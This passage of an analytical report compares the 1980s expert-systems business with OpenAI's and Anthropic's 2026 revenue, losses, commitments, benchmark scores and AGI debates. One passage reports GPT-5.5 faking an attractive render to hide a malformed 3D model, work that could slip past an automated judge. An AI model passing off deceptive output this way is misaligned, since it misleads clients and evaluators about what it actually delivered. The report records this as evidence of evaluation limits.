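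The charge does not apply to companies like DEC, which wanted correct orders and did not regard XCON as a step towards anything else. It does apply to the people Chandrasekaran complained about, who thought that more rules and faster machines would be enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum are a harder case. They avoided the simple form of the fallacy, since they said expert systems would not grow into general ones, but most of their evidence that knowledge was the missing ingredient came from narrow tasks such as Dendral's. They then assumed that a million pieces of knowledge would do for everyday life what a few hundred rules had done for chemistry. That was a first step of the kind Dreyfus distrusted, although they admitted the evidence was thinner and proposed an experiment to test the assumption.

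Two different projects were called knowledge-based AI. One was a business that sold or used programs for particular tasks, and its success can be measured by vendors' revenue, users' savings and the number of systems that stayed in use. The other was a research programme that aimed at human-level breadth, with Cyc as its clearest example, and it failed at that aim. The two shared techniques and some people, including Feigenbaum, but the record of one does not show whether the other succeeded. XCON saved money even though Cyc failed, and the research programme could have succeeded even if every vendor had closed.

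The expert systems business was far larger than Cyc. Cyc's $200 million over forty years is a fifth of the $1 billion that Senator's sources estimated for AI investment in 1985 alone. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because some of the $1 billion went to government projects with ambitions of their own. It still suggests that most people who paid for AI in the 1980s were not paying for an attempt at general intelligence, which affects how a forecaster should count the decade in a base rate.

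## Generative AI's revenue and adoption compared with the 1980s

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had about $10 billion. Their combined revenue for those three months was more than 250 times Harmon's estimate of US tool vendors' total revenue for all of 1989. The gap remains large after allowing for inflation, economic growth and what each figure leaves out.

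Anthropic's figure is the firmer one, because false statements in a registration filing can expose a company to lawsuits. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results a week later, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

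OpenAI is still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributed its figure to an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. The company's 2024 and 2025 figures are better supported because the Financial Times saw audited accounts. Two Chinese reports summarise them, 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿* and 杨's *OpenAI财务数据* (2026). Anthropic's annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and OpenAI's latest loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

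| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating loss | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $13.07 billion | $20.9 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion |

Operating losses are a better guide here than the much larger net losses in the headlines. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, mostly because of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the notes also rose in value, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss.

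### Run rates and booked revenue

Before the filing, outsiders mostly tracked Anthropic's revenue by its run rate, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. InterCapital, an investment firm, collected run-rate figures from Anthropic, Bloomberg and CNBC, so some are company statements and others are press reports. The figures rise from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026.

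The filing shows that the last of these figures, from May, was about right. Anthropic booked $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year at that pace. But when sales are growing fast, a run rate can be far higher than the year's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, about half its $9 billion run rate at the end of that year. Comparing that run rate with a year of 1980s sales would make the company look about twice as large as it was.

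InterCapital also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. InterCapital's figures show the run rate roughly tripling that quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Tripling every quarter for a year would multiply revenue by 81, so Amodei was probably giving an annualized rate.

The evidence for OpenAI's run rates is weaker. 赵 put its revenue at about $1 billion for the last quarter of 2024 and $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, which imply run rates of about $4 billion and $24 billion. Two reports for September 2026 conflict. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed sources. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), OpenAI told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion.

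The quarterly revenue fits a $50 billion run rate much better than a $70 billion one. A $70 billion run rate would mean about $5.8 billion of revenue in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. OpenAI had averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter, so its sales would have had to fall over the summer and then nearly triple. At $50 billion, revenue would have been about $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion in each of the two earlier months. Mills's sources may have been counting signed contracts that had not yet produced revenue.

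OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, and the company was nearly 20 percent below its own projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) traces the news to a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that attributed the slowdown largely to a weak reception for OpenAI's newest model. NTV adds that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

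### Adjusting for inflation and the size of the economy

Harmon's figure of $104.7 million for 1989 covers tool vendors' revenue from software and consulting. The nearest equivalent today is model companies' revenue from customers, not investment, share prices or chip sales.

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion. If its fourth quarter only equals its third, its revenue for the year would be about $50 billion. With OpenAI's expected $35 billion, the two companies' total would be about $85 billion.

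US consumer prices in 2026 are roughly 2.7 times those of 1989, so Harmon's total is worth about $283 million in 2026 dollars. This is less than Anthropic alone earned in 2024. US gross domestic product (GDP) has grown faster than prices, from about $5.6 trillion in 1989 to about $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026, so the gap is narrower as a share of GDP. The table also includes Ovum's higher estimate for the 1980s market.

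| Sellers and year | Income | In 2026 dollars | Per $100,000 of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tool vendors, 1989 (Harmon) | $104.7 million | $283 million | $1.87 |
| US tool vendors, 1989 (at Ovum's level) | $210 million | $567 million | $3.75 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $17.7 billion | About $18 billion | $57 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 estimate | $85 billion | $85 billion | $266 |

Based on Harmon's figure, the two companies' income in 2026 is about 300 times the tool vendors' after adjusting for inflation, and about 140 times as a share of GDP. For 2025, the only complete year, the multiples are about 64 and 30. All four multiples are half as large if Ovum's estimate is used instead.

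The figures are still not fully comparable, because Harmon tried to count only US sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell around the world. If half their revenue came from abroad, the smallest multiple in the table (2025, as a share of GDP, using Ovum's estimate) would fall from about 15 to about 8. Also, when a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic look bigger, but OpenAI's $35 billion alone is still more than 120 times Harmon's inflation-adjusted total.

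Other omissions lower the ratio. The modern total leaves out other sellers of generative AI, such as Google and Microsoft, whereas Harmon tried to cover all the American tool vendors. A reasonable range for the ratio is therefore about 8 to 300, with the most defensible figures in the tens for 2025 and above 100 for 2026. Most of the spread comes from the choice of year, because the modern total grew almost fivefold in twelve months.

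In 1989, AI sales at the computer maker Sun were probably about half the income of the tool vendors. Wang and Chen (2026) report in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* that the chipmaker Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter of early 2026, about four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the second quarter of the year. Not all of those chips run generative AI, and Sun was only one computer maker. Even so, including hardware would give a much larger multiple, and it would mostly measure how much companies are spending in the hope of later sales.

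### Growth rates

Generative AI has also grown much faster. INPUT's estimates for AI software and services rose 77 percent between 1984 and 1985, but Harmon's total grew only 19 percent in 1989. Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. OpenAI's grew about 3.5-fold in 2025, and the company forecasts 2.7-fold growth in 2026.

Growth from a small base is easy to exaggerate, and Anthropic earned only $41 million in 2023, well under half of what the tool vendors had earned in 1989 even without adjusting for inflation. Its growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, far faster than any estimate of the expert systems market's growth. OpenAI's flat run rate in the autumn is more worrying, although two months is too short to establish a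 trend.

NTV reports that OpenAI has told investors its revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027. To reach that figure, its monthly revenue would have to average more than twice what it was in November 2026. INPUT made equally confident forecasts in the 1980s, and they were much too high.

Lower prices also make revenue a poor guide to use. In 1989 VP-Expert, a small expert system tool for personal computers, doubled its total sales to about 60,000 copies, according to Cutter Information Corp. Harmon had expected more income from small tools, and he blamed the shortfall partly on VP-Expert's $249 price, which sellers often discounted heavily. Price cuts have had a milder effect on Anthropic. Nolan reported that price reductions and contract discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue growth. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent instead of 47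 percent. So far, Anthropic's customers have increased their use far more than needed to offset the lower prices, which did not happen with small tools for personal computers.

### How many companies and people use it

Anthropic's IPO filing contains the closest modern equivalent of the 1980s company counts. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), more than half of the companies in the Fortune 500 and over 30 percent of those in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months.

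This share is lower than the Commerce Department's 1994 estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the Fortune 500 used AI, but it uses a stricter definition. It counts only companies that spend a minimum amount with one particular supplier, so it excludes those that use only OpenAI or Google.

Still, $100,000 is very little for a company with billions of dollars in sales. It is worth about $37,000 in 1989 money, which would have bought five to seven copies of a mid-sized expert system tool. Some of these customers may be running trials, as most of Butler Cox's members were in 1987.

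The larger accounts are better evidence of serious use. Anthropic reported about 1,900 customers that each paid at least $1 million over the year, including about 250 that paid at least $10 million. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use the models. This revenue is stronger evidence of use than sales of 1980s tools, because a company could buy a copy of KEE and never use it, but it pays Anthropic mainly when a person or program uses Claude.

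Anthropic's sales are also concentrated. Five customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue, or about $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10 percent. If one of these five moved to a competitor or built its own model, Anthropic could lose more revenue than the entire expert systems industry ever earned in a year.

The Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI will be far below any figure for the Fortune 500, even when both are correct. The Bureau surveys firms of all sizes and counts a bakery with five staff the same as a bank with 200,000. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, and most have fewer than 20. If every Fortune 500 company used AI and no other firm did, the share of all firms using it would be under 0.01 percent. The Bureau also changed the wording of its AI question in November 2025, so a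 rise across that date may come partly from the new wording.

The biggest difference from the 1980s is the number of individuals using the technology. PYMNTS reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In June, 杨 had reported more than 900 million. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they treat someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. Still, no expert system had nearly as many users. VP-Expert was the dominant small expert-system tool with 60,000 copies, many of them bought by schools.

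### What customers gain

Sellers' accounts do not show whether customers gain more than they spend. The best indirect evidence is that customers keep spending more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. Customers who were losing money would be unlikely to keep increasing their spending for long.

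But they might do it for a year. Inference's early sales also looked strong, until customers decided the product was not worth its price. Many of Anthropic's customers have not yet had time to make that judgement. The number that had reached $100,000 in annual spending rose from just over 1,500 to more than 11,900 in the nine months to the end of September 2026.

Measures of output can mislead, as counts of expert systems did. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, but a company can make many more changes to its code without releasing or selling more products. Faster coding helps only if testing, design and decisions about what to build can keep up.

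Anthropic's revenue per employee also rose, from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. This is not evidence of what its customers gain either, and it overstates Anthropic's own efficiency because the company replaces staff costs with computing costs. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026.

XCON is a useful standard here because DEC could compare measurable savings with the cost of its developers. A modern customer could do the same by recording how long a task took before and after adopting the model, how often staff had to correct the model, and the total cost. Users can apply this 1980s test unchanged, but a company that has been paying for only nine months cannot have passed it yet.

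### Operating losses

Generative AI vendors are bigger than the 1980s AI vendors, but some lose much more per dollar of revenue. Four publicly traded AI vendors lost about 22 cents per dollar of revenue between 1988 and 1993. OpenAI's operating loss was about $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 and $1.09 in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost $1.76 per dollar in 2025 but only about 4 cents in the first nine months of 2026.

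One defence of these losses is that they pay for research on better models, which a company could stop if it had to. Stopping research would not quite have made OpenAI profitable in 2025. Research and development took $19.2 billion of its $34 billion in costs, so without any research it would still have spent about $14.8 billion to bring in $13.07 billion of revenue. Some of its total costs were not paid in cash, such as pay in shares and the use of Microsoft computing credits, and 赵 reported that the operating loss was about $8 billion without them. OpenAI could therefore have covered its other cash costs by cutting research far enough, but a company that stopped improving its models might lose its customers.

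The two companies' latest losses are not quite comparable. Emirates 24|7's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion* gives OpenAI's adjusted operating margin as minus 109 percent, and adjusted figures normally leave out items such as pay in shares. OpenAI's reported loss of $10.9 billion is exactly 109 percent of its $10 billion revenue, so it probably leaves them out too. The comparable figure for Anthropic would be its adjusted margin, a profit of 15 percent.

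Anthropic's ordinary operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion, so its underlying business is profitable, at least for now. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Analyst Jay Goldberg predicted that it would make a profit for one or two more quarters and then return to losses (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*).

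### Commitments to suppliers

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, about $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, and the commitments due in those twelve months would exceed it even without counting staff pay.

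Anthropic can cover a shortfall for a while. It held about $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also had a reason to sign long contracts, because demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter and it had to buy $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices. The leases that hurt Symbolics presumably looked just as sensible when that company signed them.

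Several of the suppliers are also investors. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, including $5 billion immediately, according to InterCapital. The same month, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). When Anthropic went public, six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of its shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI paid Microsoft, its early backer, about $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue that year.

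Supplier investment inflates the sales of cloud and chip companies but has little effect on the comparison with Harmon's figures. If a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a model company, which spends all of it on the provider's computers, the provider can report $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has bought anything. The model company's revenue does not change.

It would distort the model companies' revenue only if the investors also bought their products to support them. There is a little evidence of purchases by investors. Two of OpenAI's investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, paid it $303 million and $867 million in 2025. Even if all of that counted as revenue, it would be about 9 percent of OpenAI's total for the year, and some of it was surely for services that both companies wanted.

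Federal money also distorted demand in the 1980s, but those buyers paid for the product. A larger worry today is that a fall in share prices could hurt the suppliers, the model companies and their funding at the same time. Anthropic warned in its filing that its partners might be unable to raise the money for the chips it needs.

### Capital spending and the risk of a bust

Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending in 2026, on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. This is about nine times the expected revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest model companies. If the equipment lasts five years, this year's purchases alone will lose about $153 billion in value each year. Other AI products, such as advertising and recommendation systems, will pay for part of this, but the two companies' present revenue could not cover the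 rest.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places, especially among private model companies, application start-ups and speculative data centres. They define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows do not justify. In the simplest version, the price of a share is the sum of two parts:

Price = value of expected cash flows + bubble

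An investor who wants a 10 percent return will pay for a bubble only if it is likely to grow by 10 percent a year, so a bubble needs ever more optimistic buyers. The size of a bubble is hard to measure, as Anthropic's shares show. The offer price was $83, the shares opened at $111.50, and the research firm Morningstar estimated their fair value at $92. By that estimate, there was no bubble at the offer price and a bubble of $19.50 a share at the opening. Another firm, Melius Research, set a two-year target of $155, which would imply no bubble at either price.

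A share price can also crash while customers keep buying. Wang and Chen give the example of the late-1990s internet boom, when investors badly overpaid for companies in an industry that became central to the economy. Such a crash would be a commercial failure on any of the three tests used here only if it cut off funding a seller needed to survive.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, show how overinvestment can produce a bust even if a technology works. Their model tracks supply, demand and investment, with three rules:

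- Supply grows with investment and shrinks steadily without it.
- Demand recovers towards a ceiling, and falls when supply satisfies it.
- Investment grows when supply and demand are both high, and otherwise declines.

High demand attracts investment, which increases supply with a delay. The new supply then uses up the demand, investment dries up, and supply shrinks until demand has recovered enough for the cycle to start again. When Roman and Bertolotti combine this cycle with a model of how related technologies stimulate each other, too much investment or too rapid a spread produces irregular booms and busts. They compare the pattern with trading in digital collectibles and suggest that AI could face a new winter.

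The model does not predict when a bust would come or how likely it is, because it contains no revenue or cost data for AI companies. It also assumes that supplying customers temporarily satisfies their demand, but Anthropic's customers have so far bought more each year. A delay between investment and supply is realistic, though, because data centres take years to build.

### Which 1980s failures could happen again

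Sellers could fail. NTV, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, and that it had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought in its latest funding round. OpenAI still depends on new money from investors, so it cannot yet pass the seller's test. Anthropic could pass if its growth continues, but its commitments leave it little room for a bad year. As in 1989, total sales could keep rising even if one of the main sellers collapses, because its customers could move to a competitor.

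Makers of specialised hardware and owners of data centres are vulnerable to cheaper alternatives, as Symbolics was. Today's suppliers are better protected because they have multi-year contracts, but only as long as their customers can pay.

Companies could also abandon their generative AI systems, as owners abandoned about two-thirds of the early expert systems that Gill followed. One of the main causes of abandonment is weaker now, because customers of a model company do not have to write and maintain a large set of rules. However, usage-based pricing lets customers stop paying almost as soon as they stop using a model, whereas an expert systems vendor had already received the price of the tool.

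A return to the scale of the 1980s is much less likely. The two companies' combined revenue would have to fall more than 99 percent, from $85 billion a year to about $600 million, to match the share of GDP that Harmon's figures imply. Even on Ovum's estimate, it would have to fall by almost as much. A severe bust that cut revenue by 80 percent would still leave $17 billion a year, about as much as in 2025.

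OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in February 2023, so the first of these products will reach the five-year minimum for commercial success in early 2028.

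## Whether revenue is evidence of general intelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than the expert systems vendors ever did, and each earns it by selling the same few models to very different customers. Some people take this as evidence that the models are generally intelligent, or soon will be. Their argument has four steps:

1. Customers pay for a model because it does tasks they want done.
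2. Those tasks are many and unlike one another.
3. A single model that earns a great deal can therefore do many unlike tasks, so it is general.
4. If its revenue keeps rising, AI is getting closer to being transformative.

The same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion about expert systems in the 1980s. Companies used expert system shells in manufacturing, defence and finance, so the vendors' revenue came from many different tasks, but people had to write separate rules for each one. A language model is a better candidate for general intelligence because it uses the same weights for every customer.

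### What customers pay for

Sellers of generative AI mostly charge for attempts, not finished tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, lists prices of $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) a developer sends to the model and $50 per million it produces. Developers pay the same whether or not they can use the answer.

The amount spent on an AI agent can be a poor guide to its results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients on a freelance platform. AI agents receive the same instructions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent so far, Anthropic's Fable 5, produced acceptable work on 15.8 percent of the projects, or about 38. The testers allowed it up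 to $150 of model use on each project. If every attempt had used the full allowance, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with the professionals' average price of $633.

The real cost was lower, because the testers chose a limit that most attempts would not reach. But most of the money probably went to work that a client would have rejected.

A customer who got poor results would soon stop paying, so the ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests that they get better results than that on their own tasks. However, customers choose tasks that the models do well. If a company tries Claude on contracts, code and product designs, and keeps it only for code, it adds to Anthropic's revenue, but that revenue doesn't reflect the two failures. Revenue therefore overstates how reliably a model would handle a task picked at random.

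### How varied the tasks are

A product can earn billions of dollars a year by doing one thing, without being close to generally competent. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in about $29.5 billion in 2024, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in 2025. Google's search advertising business brought in about $198 billion in 2024, more than twice what the two AI companies are likely to earn in 2026.

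The argument therefore depends on what customers do with the models, and the best published data come from the two companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a sample of messages from consumer accounts and found that only 4.2 percent concerned programming. Practical advice, searches for information and writing made up nearly 80 percent, and by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of messages had nothing to do with work. By contrast, Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, accounted for 36 percent of conversations on Claude's website and 44 percent of traffic from developers and businesses that use the model through their own software.

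Both datasets are more than a year old, and they count messages or conversations, not money. A long coding session can cost a company more than thousands of short questions, so coding's share of Anthropic's revenue could be well above 44 percent.

Even so, a lot of revenue must come from other work. If coding brought in 70 percent of the roughly $50 billion that Anthropic is likely to earn in 2026, the remaining $15 billion would still be more than OpenAI's entire 2025 revenue. A breakdown of sales by type of task would be much better evidence of generality than total sales. If coding's share fell while revenue from law, accounting and design rose, that would be a good sign that the models were becoming more general.

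Coding is also an unusual speciality, because programs can do other jobs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Astra could write and run its own code while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra built different tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, they included separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the patrols. Writing code is less useful for jobs that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a ring design looks professional.

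### When adoption and capability come apart

AI companies can earn high revenue from models with limited capability. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together booked $17.7 billion that year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on puzzle games that people can solve completely. Both companies were already earning billions of dollars a quarter, so their customers did not need the ability that the games measure.

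Revenue can also lag behind capability. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity, airplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments their rules. They call measures such as adoption rates "lagging indicators" of AI's effects, and built the GDPval benchmark to test models before customers adopt them.

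Sometimes a company chooses not to sell an ability. OpenAI reported that Astra, running without its usual safeguards, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI put on sale refuses to create such attacks. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for some defenders, but at launch one of Astra's strongest abilities earned the company almost nothing.

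Over longer periods, revenue and benchmark scores have risen together. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, while Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. We would expect this if revenue tracked general intelligence, but it is weak confirmation because there was only one such period and almost any measure of AI activity rose during it.

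### Direct measures and their scores

Researchers can also test generality directly by choosing tasks and recording how often a model succeeds. The table gives the best reported scores on four such benchmarks. The last score, for Agents' Last Exam, comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it |
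| GDPval | Produce documents and files from 44 occupations | GPT-5.2 Pro: 74% at least as good as an expert's (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete whole freelance projects | Fable 5: 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out long professional workflows with checkable results | Gemini 4 Carbon: 45.9% |

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of how efficiently AI learns, designed ARC-AGI-3 so that practice on similar questions would help as little as possible. A player receives no instructions and must explore each game, work out what counts as winning and plan how to do it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and used their median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. It counts actions because a program that wins by trying everything has not learned the game as a person would.

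For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The professionals came from some of the highest-earning occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. A typical task took an expert seven hours. Other experts compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which, although the researchers say a model's style sometimes gave it away. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6 percent of its work judged at least as good as the expert's.

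In the autumn of 2025, GDPval results suggested that AI models nearly matched professionals, while Remote Labor Index results suggested that they could complete almost nothing. Much of the gap comes from the type of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, including 3D models, animated advertisements, music and architectural drawings, which took people an average of 29 hours.

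Project length does not explain the gap, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. The agents failed at some tasks that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

The July results were also further from professional work than 15.8 percent may suggest. None of the three Fable 5 projects that the Center for AI Safety displayed would have been acceptable to a client. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a bathroom whose 3D model was malformed. An automated judge would miss this unless it opened the 3D file. The Center's automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent rather than 15.8,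 a difference of about one project.

Neither work benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but more as assistants on separate tasks than as replacements for employees. In real jobs, clients change their minds, and workers have to ask questions and know how their company does things, but the benchmarks remove nearly all of this. A model with a perfect score could therefore still need people to plan the work, delegate it and check the results.

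Agents' Last Exam shows that revenue tracks ability poorly at the top of the market. The six highest-scoring models came from five companies and passed between 41 and 45.9 percent of the 122 tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed one more task than Astra (43.4 percent against 42.6 percent), but Anthropic earned about 70 percent more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

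OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 percent. It did not call the model AGI, but other people took the score as a sign that AGI had arrived. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the score spread alongside the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different tests, and TNW acknowledged that it had also printed them together without noting the difference.

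The difference lay in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize ran Astra with two of them:

- **Standard harness.** The model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. Every company's models use the same harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of about $26,000.
- **Provider Adapter harness.** The software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 percent, at a cost of about $19,000.

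Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

Supporters of the higher figure can point out that customers use Astra with these memory features switched on, and that human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI had made a similar case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replies that the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is probably a better measure of how the product performs, and the lower score a better measure of Astra's lead over its competitors.

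According to ARC Prize, neither score makes Astra AGI. It said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, whereas real work often has neither. The result is still important because ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and in the Provider Adapter harness Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. When Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI was already AGI, it failed under definitions of this kind, but it would be much harder to dismiss now.

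The games are good evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not of the other nine mental abilities in the earlier test of general competence. They are much weaker evidence of the ability to store new information for the long term, where GPT-5 scored zero, because the harness keeps Astra's reasoning only while it plays.

Astra's 42.6 percent on Agents' Last Exam does not settle whether it is generally intelligent either. The tasks come from 55 sub-industries, and a well-educated adult would also fail most of those outside their own field. The score is stronger evidence that Astra falls short of a stricter definition, such as matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the disagreement about Astra is over which definition to use, and none of these definitions includes revenue.

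### Revenue in the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless used revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI companies will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. At that point, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone is narrower than general competence, but the group expects much faster AI progress to follow it.

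Each method extends a trend until it reaches a level that the forecasters associate with the milestone:

- **Time horizon.** They use measurements by METR, a research organisation, of how long a coding task can be before AI is likely to fail at it.
- **Coding uplift.** They estimate how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.
- **Revenue.** They estimate the annual revenue that the leading AI developer would have when it reached the milestone.

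Coding uplift gets the most weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that engineers now work twice as fast with AI. In a simplified version of the model, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and the milestone arrives when engineers work 20 times as fast. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The revenue method starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. In the data so far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

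Future revenue = present revenue × 10^(increase in ECI ÷ 15)

In the model, the leading score is 161 and rises 15 points a year, so the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. The group thought this growth would soon slow and used five- to sevenfold growth a year instead, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase in revenue for every 18 to 21 points.

The forecast also depended on a guess about the revenue at which the milestone would arrive. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year. If that grew sixfold annually, it would reach $1 trillion in about 18 months and $10 trillion in about 33 months, so a tenfold error in the guess moves the date by only 15 months. The growth rate matters more. If revenue doubled each year instead, reaching $1 trillion would take almost four years.

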